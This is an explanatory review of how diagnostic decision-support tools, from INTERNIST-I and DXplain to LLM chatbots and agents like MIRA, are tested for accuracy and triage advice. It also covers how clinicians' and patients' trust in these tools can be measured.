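# How well clinicians and patients judge the reliability of diagnostic decision-support tools

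## The tools and what it means to judge them

A diagnostic decision-support tool, or tool for short, is a computer program that takes information about a sick person and returns a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a recommendation on how urgently to seek care. Clinicians use differential diagnosis generators, which produce a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. Lay people use symptom checkers, which take symptoms and return possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer free-text questions in products such as ChatGPT, now do both jobs.

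### One patient, two tools

In this invented example, a 54-year-old man with high blood pressure is carrying a box upstairs when a severe pain starts in his chest and goes through to his back. It eases a little once he sits down, and he opens a symptom checker on his phone and enters "chest pain". An older type of checker asks one question at a time and gives him buttons for the answers. It asks his age, whether the pain spreads to an arm, whether he is short of breath, and whether it hurts more when he presses on the spot. An LLM lets him write whatever he likes and may reply without asking any questions. The reply he gets lists muscle strain, acid reflux and angina as possible causes and tells him to see a doctor within 24 hours.

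The man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which can kill within hours. Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where. It is called self-triage when patients decide for themselves. Advising this man to wait a day is under-triage, because the advice is less urgent than his condition requires. A checker that sent a man with a strained muscle to the emergency department would over-triage him.

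His wife drives him to the hospital anyway. The doctor there enters his details into a differential diagnosis generator. He is 54 and has hypertension, with sudden severe chest pain radiating to the back, blood pressure of 178/96 in the right arm and 142/84 in the left, and no sign of a major heart attack on the ECG. The tool returns a ranked list: acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), aortic dissection, pericarditis, and spasm of the gullet. An LLM would probably add a paragraph of reasons and suggest a scan.

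Whether that list is right depends on the scoring rule. Testers usually report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the tool's first k suggestions. This list fails at k = 1 but succeeds at k = 3. In a test, the man's history would serve as a vignette (a written patient case) and the dissection as its reference standard, which means both the answer that counts as correct and the procedure used to establish it. Here the procedure is a CT scan, but for many vignettes it is the opinion of a few doctors, which is less reliable.

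The doctor can also check a doubtful list, whereas the patient at home had only his pain and a phone. She has two blood pressure readings that differ by 36 points, a classic sign of dissection, and she can order the scan.

### From INTERNIST-I to chatbots

INTERNIST-I was an early attempt to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller built it at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. The team profiled several hundred diseases and gave each finding in a profile numbers for how strongly it should suggest the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. The program added points for findings the disease explained, subtracted points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings the patient lacked, and ranked the diseases by their totals.

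In the 1980s the Pittsburgh group moved this knowledge base to the personal computer as QMR, short for Quick Medical Reference, and changed the doctor's role. In 1990 Miller and his colleague Fred Masarie argued against what they called the "Greek oracle" model, in which a doctor enters the case and waits for a diagnosis. They wanted the doctor to guide the program and reject its poor suggestions, so the program is useful only to the extent that the doctor can recognise them.

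DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, dates from the same decade. It takes a list of findings and returns common and rare diseases separately, with the reasons for each. Isabel followed in Britain in the early 2000s. Jason Maude founded the company after doctors missed a dangerous complication of chickenpox in his three-year-old daughter, and the tool is named after her. Isabel accepts free text and matches it against written descriptions of diseases.

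Health websites brought symptom checkers to the public in the 2000s, and in the 2010s apps such as Ada and Buoy turned them into interviews on a phone. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. An LLM generates its list of possible diagnoses from patterns in its training text, sometimes with retrieved documents, rather than from disease profiles written for it. Its output is fluent prose that can differ from one attempt to the next.

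Patients and clinicians now have their own products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and US users can connect their medical records to it, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). Clinicians have OpenEvidence, a free platform that answers questions from journals and guidelines. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) reports that its maker states in a legal notice that it is not meant as a diagnostic platform. Doctors nonetheless use it to double-check diagnoses, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. Anyone deciding what to test should look mainly at how people use a product rather than at its label.

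### Who uses them in 2026

The recent figures come from the United States, and the fullest count of clinicians covers users of OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' questions and 17.3% of nurse practitioners', while treatment and management accounted for about a third in both groups, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* OpenEvidence supplied the data, and three of the study's authors work for the company. The researchers counted 556,200 physicians over the whole period, fewer than the roughly 650,000 the company had claimed in the spring, though the two counts may define a user differently.

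Surveys give very different estimates of how many doctors use AI, depending on the question. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 17% of physicians reported using AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. The AMA's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers; 72% named at least one. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 76% of primary care doctors in a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians said they use AI to gather information about symptoms and conditions. A doctor who uses AI to look up the causes of tearing chest pain could truthfully answer yes to Gallup's question and no to the AMA's question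 about diagnosis. According to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), more than half of physicians told Doximity, which has its own AI tool to promote, that they use AI daily. Only 20% of the clinicians in the Gallup survey had received any formal training in AI.

A February and March poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It found that 27% had looked up symptoms or conditions and 16% had sought help in deciding whether to see a doctor, which is self-triage. KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% were using AI for health information at least monthly by May, up from 17% two years earlier. Gallup estimated that about a quarter of adults had done so in the past 30 days in late 2025, and Pew estimated that about two in ten did so "at least sometimes".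 Much of the difference between these estimates comes from their different time frames. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a Texas woman who consults ChatGPT about symptoms before she books an appointment. She told the agency, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not."

Digital Health relays a figure from OpenAI of around 40 million US adults a day for ChatGPT Health, which seems too high. KFF's 29% amounts to something like 77 million adults using any AI tool for health in a month, so a product a few weeks old would have had to reach about half of them every day. The figure more plausibly covers everyone in the world who asks ChatGPT a health question. The polls may also miss some people who use older symptom checkers, because KFF asks about "AI tools or chatbots" and they may not think of a symptom checker as either.

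### Right, believed, and believed when right

People tend to confuse three questions about these tools: how often the tool is right, how often its user believes it, and whether the user believes it more when it is right.

Popularity is often treated as evidence of accuracy. In July OpenEvidence (2026) publicised a result from a randomised study of 101 US physicians. In the arm where physicians could choose any resource, they used its platform in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company called revealed preference "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool", because physicians do not go back to tools that fail them. That holds only if physicians find out when a tool has failed. They will notice if it sends them to a paper that does not exist, but if it leads them to miss a dissection, the patient may go home and turn up at another hospital without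 the doctor ever hearing about it. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the newspaper Avvenire, similarly complains that when use is equated with trust, a tool's spread is taken as proof that it can be trusted.

A tool's accuracy also doesn't establish how accurate its users will be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning when working alone. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. The model is now outdated, but the trial shows that a tool can score much higher than the physicians using it. The tool's own score isn't always a safe guide to its performance in practice either. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians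 put millions of clinical questions to AI tools each week, but evaluators still rely largely on hypothetical or exam-style ones.

Researchers have studied belief mostly by asking people about it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on what one expects of the system. Of the 140 studies in their review, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-report. Such questionnaires can show that doctors like a tool, but not whether their trust rises and falls with the quality of its advice.

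### Four outcomes

The advice a user receives is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not. The case of the man with the dissection can illustrate all four combinations.

| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** (dissection) | Appropriate reliance: she orders the scan and finds the tear | Under-reliance: she stays with her own guess of a heart attack |
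| **Advice wrong** (heart attack) | Over-reliance: she gives blood thinners, which can worsen the bleeding | Appropriate rejection: she notices the difference between the arms and orders the scan |

Over-reliance is following the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. A warning banner that makes users distrust all of the tool's advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a tester who counts only over-reliance can mistake general suspicion for good judgement.

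The table does not show what the doctor thought before seeing the tool's answer. If she already suspected a dissection, her agreement with the tool is weak evidence that it influenced her. Two measures therefore use only the decisions where the user and the tool initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switched to the tool's answer, among those where the user was initially wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the user kept the right answer, among those where the user was initially right and the tool was wrong.

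Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, even when evidence contradicts it. It is one of the causes of over-reliance. A doctor shows automation bias if they see the 36-point gap and know what it means, but still treat the patient for a heart attack because it was first on the list. A junior who has never learned the sign may check everything she can think of and still follow the wrong advice. More time for checking might help the first doctor but would do little for the junior.

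Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of mistake that users make with such aids. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the doctor gives blood thinners for a heart attack the patient is not having. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not mention it. Suppose the list had contained only heart, lung and gullet, and the doctor had stopped after checking those. She would not have accepted any false advice, but to avoid the error she would have had to notice what the list left out. Sánchez reviews image-reading experiments that found both kinds of error. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect and also when it missed a cancer, though the studies were small or not randomised.

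Researchers have to test for errors of commission and omission separately. They often use seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into the advice to see whether users catch them. Putting a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list tests for commission, while deleting the correct one tests for omission. A study that uses only the first method can miss errors of omission.

### Equal trust, unequal judgement

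Suppose two doctors see the same ten pieces of advice, seven right and three wrong, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely each piece is to be right.

| | Rating of each of the 7 right pieces | Rating of each of the 3 wrong pieces | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Dr Baker | 88 | 28 | 70 |

Adams and Baker would both average 70 on a survey of trust. But if each acts on any advice rated above 50, Adams follows all ten pieces, including the three wrong ones, while Baker follows only the seven right ones. A third doctor who rated the right advice 58 and the wrong advice 98 would also average 70, and her patients would do better if she reversed her ratings.

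Calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often it proves right, is also not enough to assess a user's judgment. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the diagnoses to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. A user's trust can be measured in the same way. Adams is perfectly calibrated because he gives a trust rating of 70 to advice that is right 70% of the time. Baker is less well calibrated because she gives 88 to advice that is always right and 28 to advice that is always wrong. Most patients would still prefer Baker, so a test of users needs to report both how well their trust distinguishes right advice from wrong and how closely its level matches the tool's accuracy.

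The public polls do not distinguish an Adams from a Baker. In KFF's spring poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. Using it may have taught them that the advice was good, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. In May KFF asked a more relevant question, whether people could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. Some 56% of adults were confident that they could, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. But people were rating themselves, and Adams might well have said yes.

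## Testing a differential diagnosis generator on known cases

To assess how well a clinician judges a tool, we need to know which of the tool's advice was right. For a differential diagnosis generator, testers usually establish this by entering cases with known diagnoses and checking whether the tool lists the correct one. They choose the cases, set the reference standard, enter the findings, score the list and, in some studies, compare the score with clinicians' performance. A decision at any of these steps can change the result by ten percentage points or more.

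### Choosing the cases

Testers have long favoured the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has printed since 1923. An expert physician receives the history and test results, reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns what the patient had. The cases suit testing because they are hard, usually have a firm final diagnosis, and include an expert's attempt. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built the benchmark CPC-Bench from 7,102 of these conferences. But they warn that the conferences are teaching material, dense with information and skewed towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones.

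Testing on ordinary patients better shows how a tool would perform in an ordinary clinic, and their cases are not necessarily easier for an LLM. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* tested three products on structured clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 lung patients. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, Microsoft Copilot in 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 48.3%. The physicians' primary diagnosis matched it in 90.8%. The physicians' figure is probably inflated, because the reference was also a physician's diagnosis, and two diagnoses from the same clinic tend to agree.

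Unpublished hard cases are scarcer than published ones. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) used 36, which three academic medical centres had compiled from real patients more than twenty years earlier. An LLM is unlikely to have been trained on the answers. But with only 36 cases, each one changes a tool's score by almost three percentage points, so one tool can beat another by several cases through luck.

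### Fixing the right answer

A biopsy, an autopsy, a definitive test or a long follow-up can establish what a patient had. When none of these is available, testers use the discharge diagnosis or a panel's consensus, which lets them include more cases.

Buckley and colleagues' work shows how much the choice of reference diagnosis can matter. Their system, Dr CaBot, has an LLM search the medical literature and then write up a case in the manner of an NEJM expert. Running on GPT-5.4, it read the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illness doctors could not explain. The Network had examined and diagnosed 26 of these patients, and CaBot named the diagnosis in 13 cases (50%). For the other 46, the reference was only the Network's leading hypothesis, drawn from the patient's records, and CaBot named it in 33 (72%).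 A hypothesis drawn from records is presumably easier to reproduce from a referral letter, whether or not it is true. The combined figure of 64% includes matches with both the diagnoses and the unconfirmed hypotheses.

The tester also has to remove the diagnosis from the case, because otherwise the test partly measures whether the tool can find an answer that is already written there. Some of the Network's letters already mentioned the diagnosis that later served as the reference. Among 26 letters that did not, CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in only eight (31%). For *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers deleted the admitting, imaging and pathological diagnoses from real admission records but kept the descriptions of how the scans and samples looked.

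### Entering the findings

Unlike an LLM, DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary of more than 6,100 findings, so someone has to translate each case into those terms. A translator who knows the diagnosis may favour the findings that point to it. To guard against this, Feldman and colleagues, who work at the laboratory that developed DXplain, recruited six physicians from outside the DXplain team who did not know the diagnoses. Three of them marked findings in each case, and only findings marked by at least two were kept. Two of the researchers, who also did not know the diagnoses, then converted these findings into DXplain's terms.

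The physicians almost always agreed on what the findings were, but not on which ones were relevant to the diagnosis. Of the findings that at least one of the three considered relevant, only about 20% were chosen by all three, and half were chosen by only one. In everyday use, a doctor makes that selection alone. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 36 cases when it received every finding and in 23 when it received only the relevant ones. Leaving out the laboratory results made a bigger difference, reducing the number from 26 to 20 for DXplain and from 23 to 15 for ChatGPT-4.

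A generator's accuracy also depends on how much of the illness's course the tester enters. Buckley and colleagues divided 377 NEJM cases into successive events, such as the months at home before admission. OpenAI's o3 included the right diagnosis in 27% of its lists after the first event, and its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth. A tester who enters the complete work-up measures accuracy at a stage when a doctor may no longer need the tool.

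An LLM's answers vary between attempts, so one run isn't enough to test it. In the study of rare blood diseases, the researchers ran each model five times on every record.

### Scoring the list

The tester first has to decide what counts as a match. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pregnant woman in an NEJM case whose heart attack probably came from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4's list included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. A lenient scorer might give some credit because both are heart complications of pregnancy, but the answer is wrong. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores for 80 NEJM cases. The two physicians who scored OpenAI's o1-preview for *Superhuman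 performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) agreed on 84% of 143 cases.

Exact matching is easy to repeat but penalises harmless differences in wording. Partial matching gives credit for a close answer that would have led to the right treatment, but it requires more judgement. Feldman and colleagues used a list of acceptable synonyms written by the case authors. Reese and colleagues had software look up each answer in a catalogue of diseases and accept a general name where the reference diagnosis was a close subtype. Buckley and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-4.1, as the judge, and its ratings matched physicians' on 86% of 1,467 lists. Using an LLM this way is cheap and repeatable, but if most of the errors in the other 14% favoured the tool, the tool's score could be several points too high.

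The length of the list also matters. Suppose a tool lists ten diagnoses for each of 100 cases and includes the correct one in 70. Its top-10 accuracy is 70%, but 930 of its 1,000 entries are wrong. In 70 of the lists, the clinician has to pick the correct diagnosis out of ten. The other 30 lists don't contain it, but they look just like the rest. With the same tool score, a clinician who picked one entry at random from every list would be right about 7 times in 100, while one who always recognised the correct diagnosis when it was listed would be right 70 times.

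The 7% is low partly because of how it is calculated. If each list has k entries and at most one is right, the share of right entries is the top-k accuracy divided by k, so even a perfect tool with ten entries per case would reach only 10%. Some wrong entries are also useful, since a doctor needs to think of the alternatives to exclude them. But the doctor still has to sort through the list, and top-10 accuracy doesn't measure that work. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* describes a test much like the example, using three models from 2023 on 392 published cases. Physicians accepted 823 of the 11,698 listed diagnoses as correct, also 7%. GPT-4, the best of the three, included the right diagnosis in 86.7% of cases and put it first in 54.6%. Reporting both figures gives the reader some idea of how much sorting is left.

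A short list is closer to what a busy doctor will read, and it forces the tool to narrow the possibilities. A long list suits a tool meant to remind doctors of diagnoses they might overlook. Experts also produce long lists. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for 75 cases from the Massachusetts General series, the hospital's discussants named 16.8 conditions on average and GPT-4 named 15.5.

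Asking for a long list may also change the order of the diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for at least 25 diagnoses, and it placed the correct one in the first five in 13 of 36 cases. They cite another test of the same model on the same cases, in which the correct diagnosis was among the top six in 22 cases (61%). They regard the two results as consistent because 23 of their own lists contained the correct diagnosis somewhere. But the difference near the top of the list is large, and the wording of the request or differences in scoring may explain it.

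### Four programs in 1994 and a pooled figure of 70%

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), the classic comparison from the era of desktop programs, tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The researchers entered the cases into each program using its developer's vocabulary. The correct diagnosis appeared in the output for 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program.

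Experts had drawn up a list of reasonable diagnoses for each case, and on average the programs suggested fewer than half of them. Only 19% to 37% of the programs' suggestions were relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. The researchers concluded that the programs were for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Miller and Masarie had argued much the same four years earlier, and this study added a measure of how many suggestions physicians would have to ignore.

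Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled 28 studies and found that the tools included the correct diagnosis somewhere in their lists in 70% of cases. Isabel had the highest rate, at 89%, and DXplain reached 68%. Individual results ranged from 25% to 98%, and a statistical test indicated that nearly all of this variation came from real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to how any one tool will perform. The lists also differed in length, with QMR producing 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study and Isabel producing 13 in another. Riches and colleagues called the result "accurate diagnosis retrieval" rather than "accuracy". Two studies recorded how often the correct diagnosis came first, which was in 28% and 23% of cases.

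Seven of the studies also had a comparison group, mostly of doctors, and the pooled difference was close to zero with a wide margin of error. Retrieval was worse on complex cases, where a doctor would most want help. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, a later trial protocol, argues that most of these studies had a high risk of bias from case selection and funding, and that researchers had usually run the tools retrospectively. Only three of the 36 articles in the review described use in real time.

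### LLMs against older tools

Feldman and colleagues ran their comparison in early 2024 with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so its LLM results are already out of date. When given every finding and the laboratory results, DXplain included the correct diagnosis among its first 25 in 72% of cases, ChatGPT-4 in 64% and Gemini in 58%. None of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three cases when the first 25 diagnoses were counted, but by only one when the first five were. The more useful finding may be that the tools missed different cases. DXplain listed the diagnosis in more than half of those that either LLM missed, and each LLM found some that DXplain did not, which is a reason to try them together. The study had no physician baseline.

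Reese and colleagues compared seven LLMs with Exomiser, a program that geneticists use to match a patient's abnormalities to rare inherited diseases. They took 5,213 patients from published reports and reduced each case to a list of standard coded signs, 16 on average. Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases and in the top ten in 58.5%. The best LLM, a 2024 model called o1-preview, ranked it first in 23.6% and in the top ten in 36.8%. The group includes developers of Exomiser, which was built to take coded signs. The LLMs received the same signs inserted into a template instead of a doctor's narrative. Physicians took no part in this test either.

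In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its differential for 78.3% of 143 NEJM cases, about twice its top-10 result here. The two tests differ in diseases, input format and scoring, so neither figure measures o1-preview's accuracy in general. Comparing models on the same cases gives better evidence of progress. On 70 NEJM cases that earlier researchers had given to GPT-4, o1-preview produced the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4.

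### Which clinicians?

Whether a tool beats doctors depends partly on which doctors the tester chooses. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a medically tuned LLM with a literature search, on 82 case reports of hormonal and metabolic disease. Each doctor gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers.

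| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among four |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Senior specialist | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| Junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents | 23.4% | 30.7% |

One could truthfully say either that PULSE beat specialists by more than twenty points or that a specialist beat PULSE. Huang and colleagues describe PULSE as matching the senior specialist because the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. But 82 cases are too few to establish that two scores are equal, and the comparison included only one senior specialist.

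The most widely reported comparison of 2026 tested MIRA, a system from Dresden and Heidelberg. *Nature* published the paper, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, by Ferber, Hilgers, Höper and colleagues, on 17 June (Nature Asia, 2026). MIRA is an agent, meaning it chooses its own next step instead of diagnosing from a complete case description. It works in a simulated hospital record system, where it questions patients, orders tests and scans, prescribes drugs and decides whether to admit them. It has 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, according to Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. A second AI plays the patient, and according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, its answers match the histories in the clinical notes of real emergency patients.

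Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives MIRA's diagnostic accuracy as 87.8% across 311 cases, against 78.1% for physicians, a lead of about 30 cases. NDTV gives MIRA 87.1% across more than 500 cases and the physicians the same 78.1%. The most likely explanation is that the physicians worked through only the 311 cases, in which case 87.8% is the figure to compare with theirs. Topol describes the main baseline as four board-certified physicians. A mixed group of two such physicians and two residents did worse. The Next Web points out that the patients were text-only simulations. According to The Decoder, the underlying LLM was already out of date when the paper appeared, so a newer model might do better on the same test.

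### How a good score can mislead

An LLM's training text may include the test cases and their answers. Testers call this contamination, and it means a model can score well by recalling answers instead of working out a diagnosis. NEJM cases are an obvious risk because the journal publishes the solution with each case. Researchers who use them address this concern by comparing a model's performance on cases from before and after its training cut-off. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reports that o1-preview scored 79.8% on cases from before its cut-off and 73.5% on later ones, with no significant difference between the two.

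This is only partly reassuring, because the percentages imply that about 34 of the 143 cases came after the cut-off. With so few, the data are consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of more than twenty percentage points. Using unpublished cases protects better against memorisation. The cases in the Exomiser comparison had all been published, but if the LLMs had memorised the reports, that did not help them enough to outperform Exomiser.

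Even when the model has never seen the case, an expert has usually prepared it. Someone decided to measure the blood pressure in both arms of the man with the dissection, so a tool given both readings starts with much of the diagnostic work done. Buckley and colleagues tested part of this effect by removing normal findings that a doctor had looked for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. The share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place fell by only two or three points. However, the abnormal results stayed in, and those also existed only because a doctor had ordered the tests. MIRA addresses the problem better because it has to ask its own questions and order its own tests, but its simulated patient can only report what a clinician chose to record.

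Defenders have also used less polished cases. The o1-preview researchers included the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the bias towards rare diseases may suit tools meant for patients like those of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network.

The doctors in these comparisons often get a typed case and have to answer alone, so they cannot examine the patient, wait a day or ask a colleague. According to the emergency-department protocol, doctors consult one another frequently and this improves their accuracy substantially, so a baseline of doctors working alone is probably too low. The best reply to this objection comes from comparisons with the NEJM's own discussants, who argue their cases at length and cite the literature. Buckley and colleagues had physicians rate CaBot's write-ups, produced with o3, against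 the discussants' on 22 cases without knowing which was which. CaBot scored higher on all four measures, but these were the quality of the list, the justification, the citations and how engaging the text was, so a well-written wrong answer could still have earned marks.

Finally, top-k accuracy gives every miss the same weight. One of the cases DXplain missed in Feldman and colleagues' test was an aortic dissection. The patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the program's knowledge base counted that duration too heavily against the diagnosis. This miss lowered DXplain's score by the same amount as missing cryoglobulinaemia, a blood protein disorder that seldom kills within hours. Two tools could each find 70 diagnoses in 100, yet one might miss ten emergencies and the other none. Testers can show this difference by marking in advance the conditions that a doctor must not miss and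 reporting the hit rate for those separately.

Feldman and colleagues make a modest case for the simple score. They did not rate the quality of the lists, and they call the presence of the diagnosis a "foundational prerequisite" for a later study of clinicians using the tool, since a list without it is less likely to help anyone. Other researchers have begun to score more than the diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) also graded second opinions on NEJM cases for safety, factual grounding and usefulness. It used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate an LLM judge, which then scored eight models on another 190. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component. The judge's ability to recognise dangerous omissions depends on how many the physicians caught in the first 110 cases.

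## Testing a symptom checker's advice on urgency

Someone with chest pain at home needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight more than they need the name of a disease. Testers of symptom checkers therefore score the advice on urgency, usually alongside the diagnoses. This advice can be hard to score even though the scale has only three or four levels, because doctors disagree about how urgent many cases are and an LLM's advice often falls between two levels.

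### The 2015 audit and its successors

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) carried out the first systematic test in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, and most later researchers copied their method. They took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources: 15 in which the patient needed emergency care (e.g. for a pulmonary embolism), 15 in which the patient needed a doctor but not an emergency department (e.g. for a middle-ear infection), and 15 in which self-care was enough (e.g. for a cold). Two physicians rated the urgency of each case separately and then discussed their disagreements. A researcher from outside the team entered the cases into 23 free English-language symptom checkers.

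The checkers gave the right level of urgency in 57% of cases, with individual tools ranging from 33% to 78%. They were right in 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-emergencies and 33% of the self-care cases. I.M. Matters (2015), a publication of the American College of Physicians, called them "generally risk averse". A tester needs the figures for all three levels, because a tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would be right in every emergency but in only a third of cases overall. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases and among their first 20 suggestions in 58%.

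*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. Six of the studies measured triage accuracy, with averages ranging from 48.8% to 90.1%. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers tested the tools. The lowest average came from the records of emergency patients with HIV or hepatitis C, and the highest from 200 primary-care vignettes. The study with the highest average also measured how often the advice was safe, and overly cautious advice can count as safe.

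The caution that Semigran and colleagues found was common but not universal. In an Australian study, symptom checkers gave the right advice on urgency in 63% of emergencies and 30% of non-urgent cases. When other researchers tested WebMD's checker on a set of eye problems, its advice was right in 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-emergencies. All these tools predate LLMs, so the figures are out of date, but testers still use the method.

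A tool should be compared with the judgement patients would otherwise rely on. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies by Kopka and colleagues, makes this comparison. Symptom checkers chose the right level of urgency in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, LLMs in 57.8% to 76.0%, and lay people without a tool in 47.3% to 62.4%. The LLMs all date from before the spring of 2025. The figures come from different studies with different cases, so they cannot be used to rank the three groups, but some symptom checkers scored well below the range for lay people. Kopka and colleagues neither recommend nor discourage the tools in general, and advise judging each one for a particular use and group of users.

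Even if a tool scored higher than lay people on the same cases, that would not show whether it helps them. Suppose lay people get 60 of 100 cases right and a tool gets 70. If the tool is right in all of their 60 and ten more, people who always followed it would correct ten mistakes and make no new ones. But it might be right in only 35 of their 60 and in 35 of the other 40. People who always followed it would then correct 35 mistakes and make 25 new ones, some of which could be missed emergencies. A tester has to look at which cases the people and the tool get wrong, and later at what people do with the advice.

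### Faults of the method and the SCARF remedies

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, sort a decade of criticism of the 2015 method into four groups: the cases, how people enter them, the reference standard and the scoring. They combine researchers' proposed remedies into the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF).

Textbook vignettes describe clear-cut illness, and the clinicians who wrote them usually already knew the diagnosis and test results. Some describe problems that few people would look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which patients recognise once they have had them. The equal split between urgency levels is also artificial. Suppose 5% of a checker's real users had an emergency, 45% needed a doctor and 50% needed only self-care. If the 2015 tools kept the same accuracy at each level, their overall accuracy would be about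 45%, compared with 56% for an equal split.

Under SCARF, testers first define the decision and population they want to study. They then sample real patients' cases in proportion to how often people bring each complaint to symptom checkers. RepVig, an earlier framework, describes the sampling procedure, and its validation study includes a ready-made set of vignettes for self-triage. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 vignettes, largely because one person can enter that many in a reasonable time, but they acknowledge that nobody has established the best number.

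Testers then try the vignettes on some checkers and drop any vignette that does not help separate good tools from bad. The main criterion is the item-total correlation, which measures whether the tools that get a vignette right also tend to do well on the whole set. Testers remove a vignette if its correlation is zero or negative. They may also remove one that no tool solves, but they can keep it if it is plausible and physicians can solve it. Good and bad tools may both miss a dangerous illness that presents unusually, so removing all such cases would overstate how safe the tools are. Kopka and Feufel note that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations.

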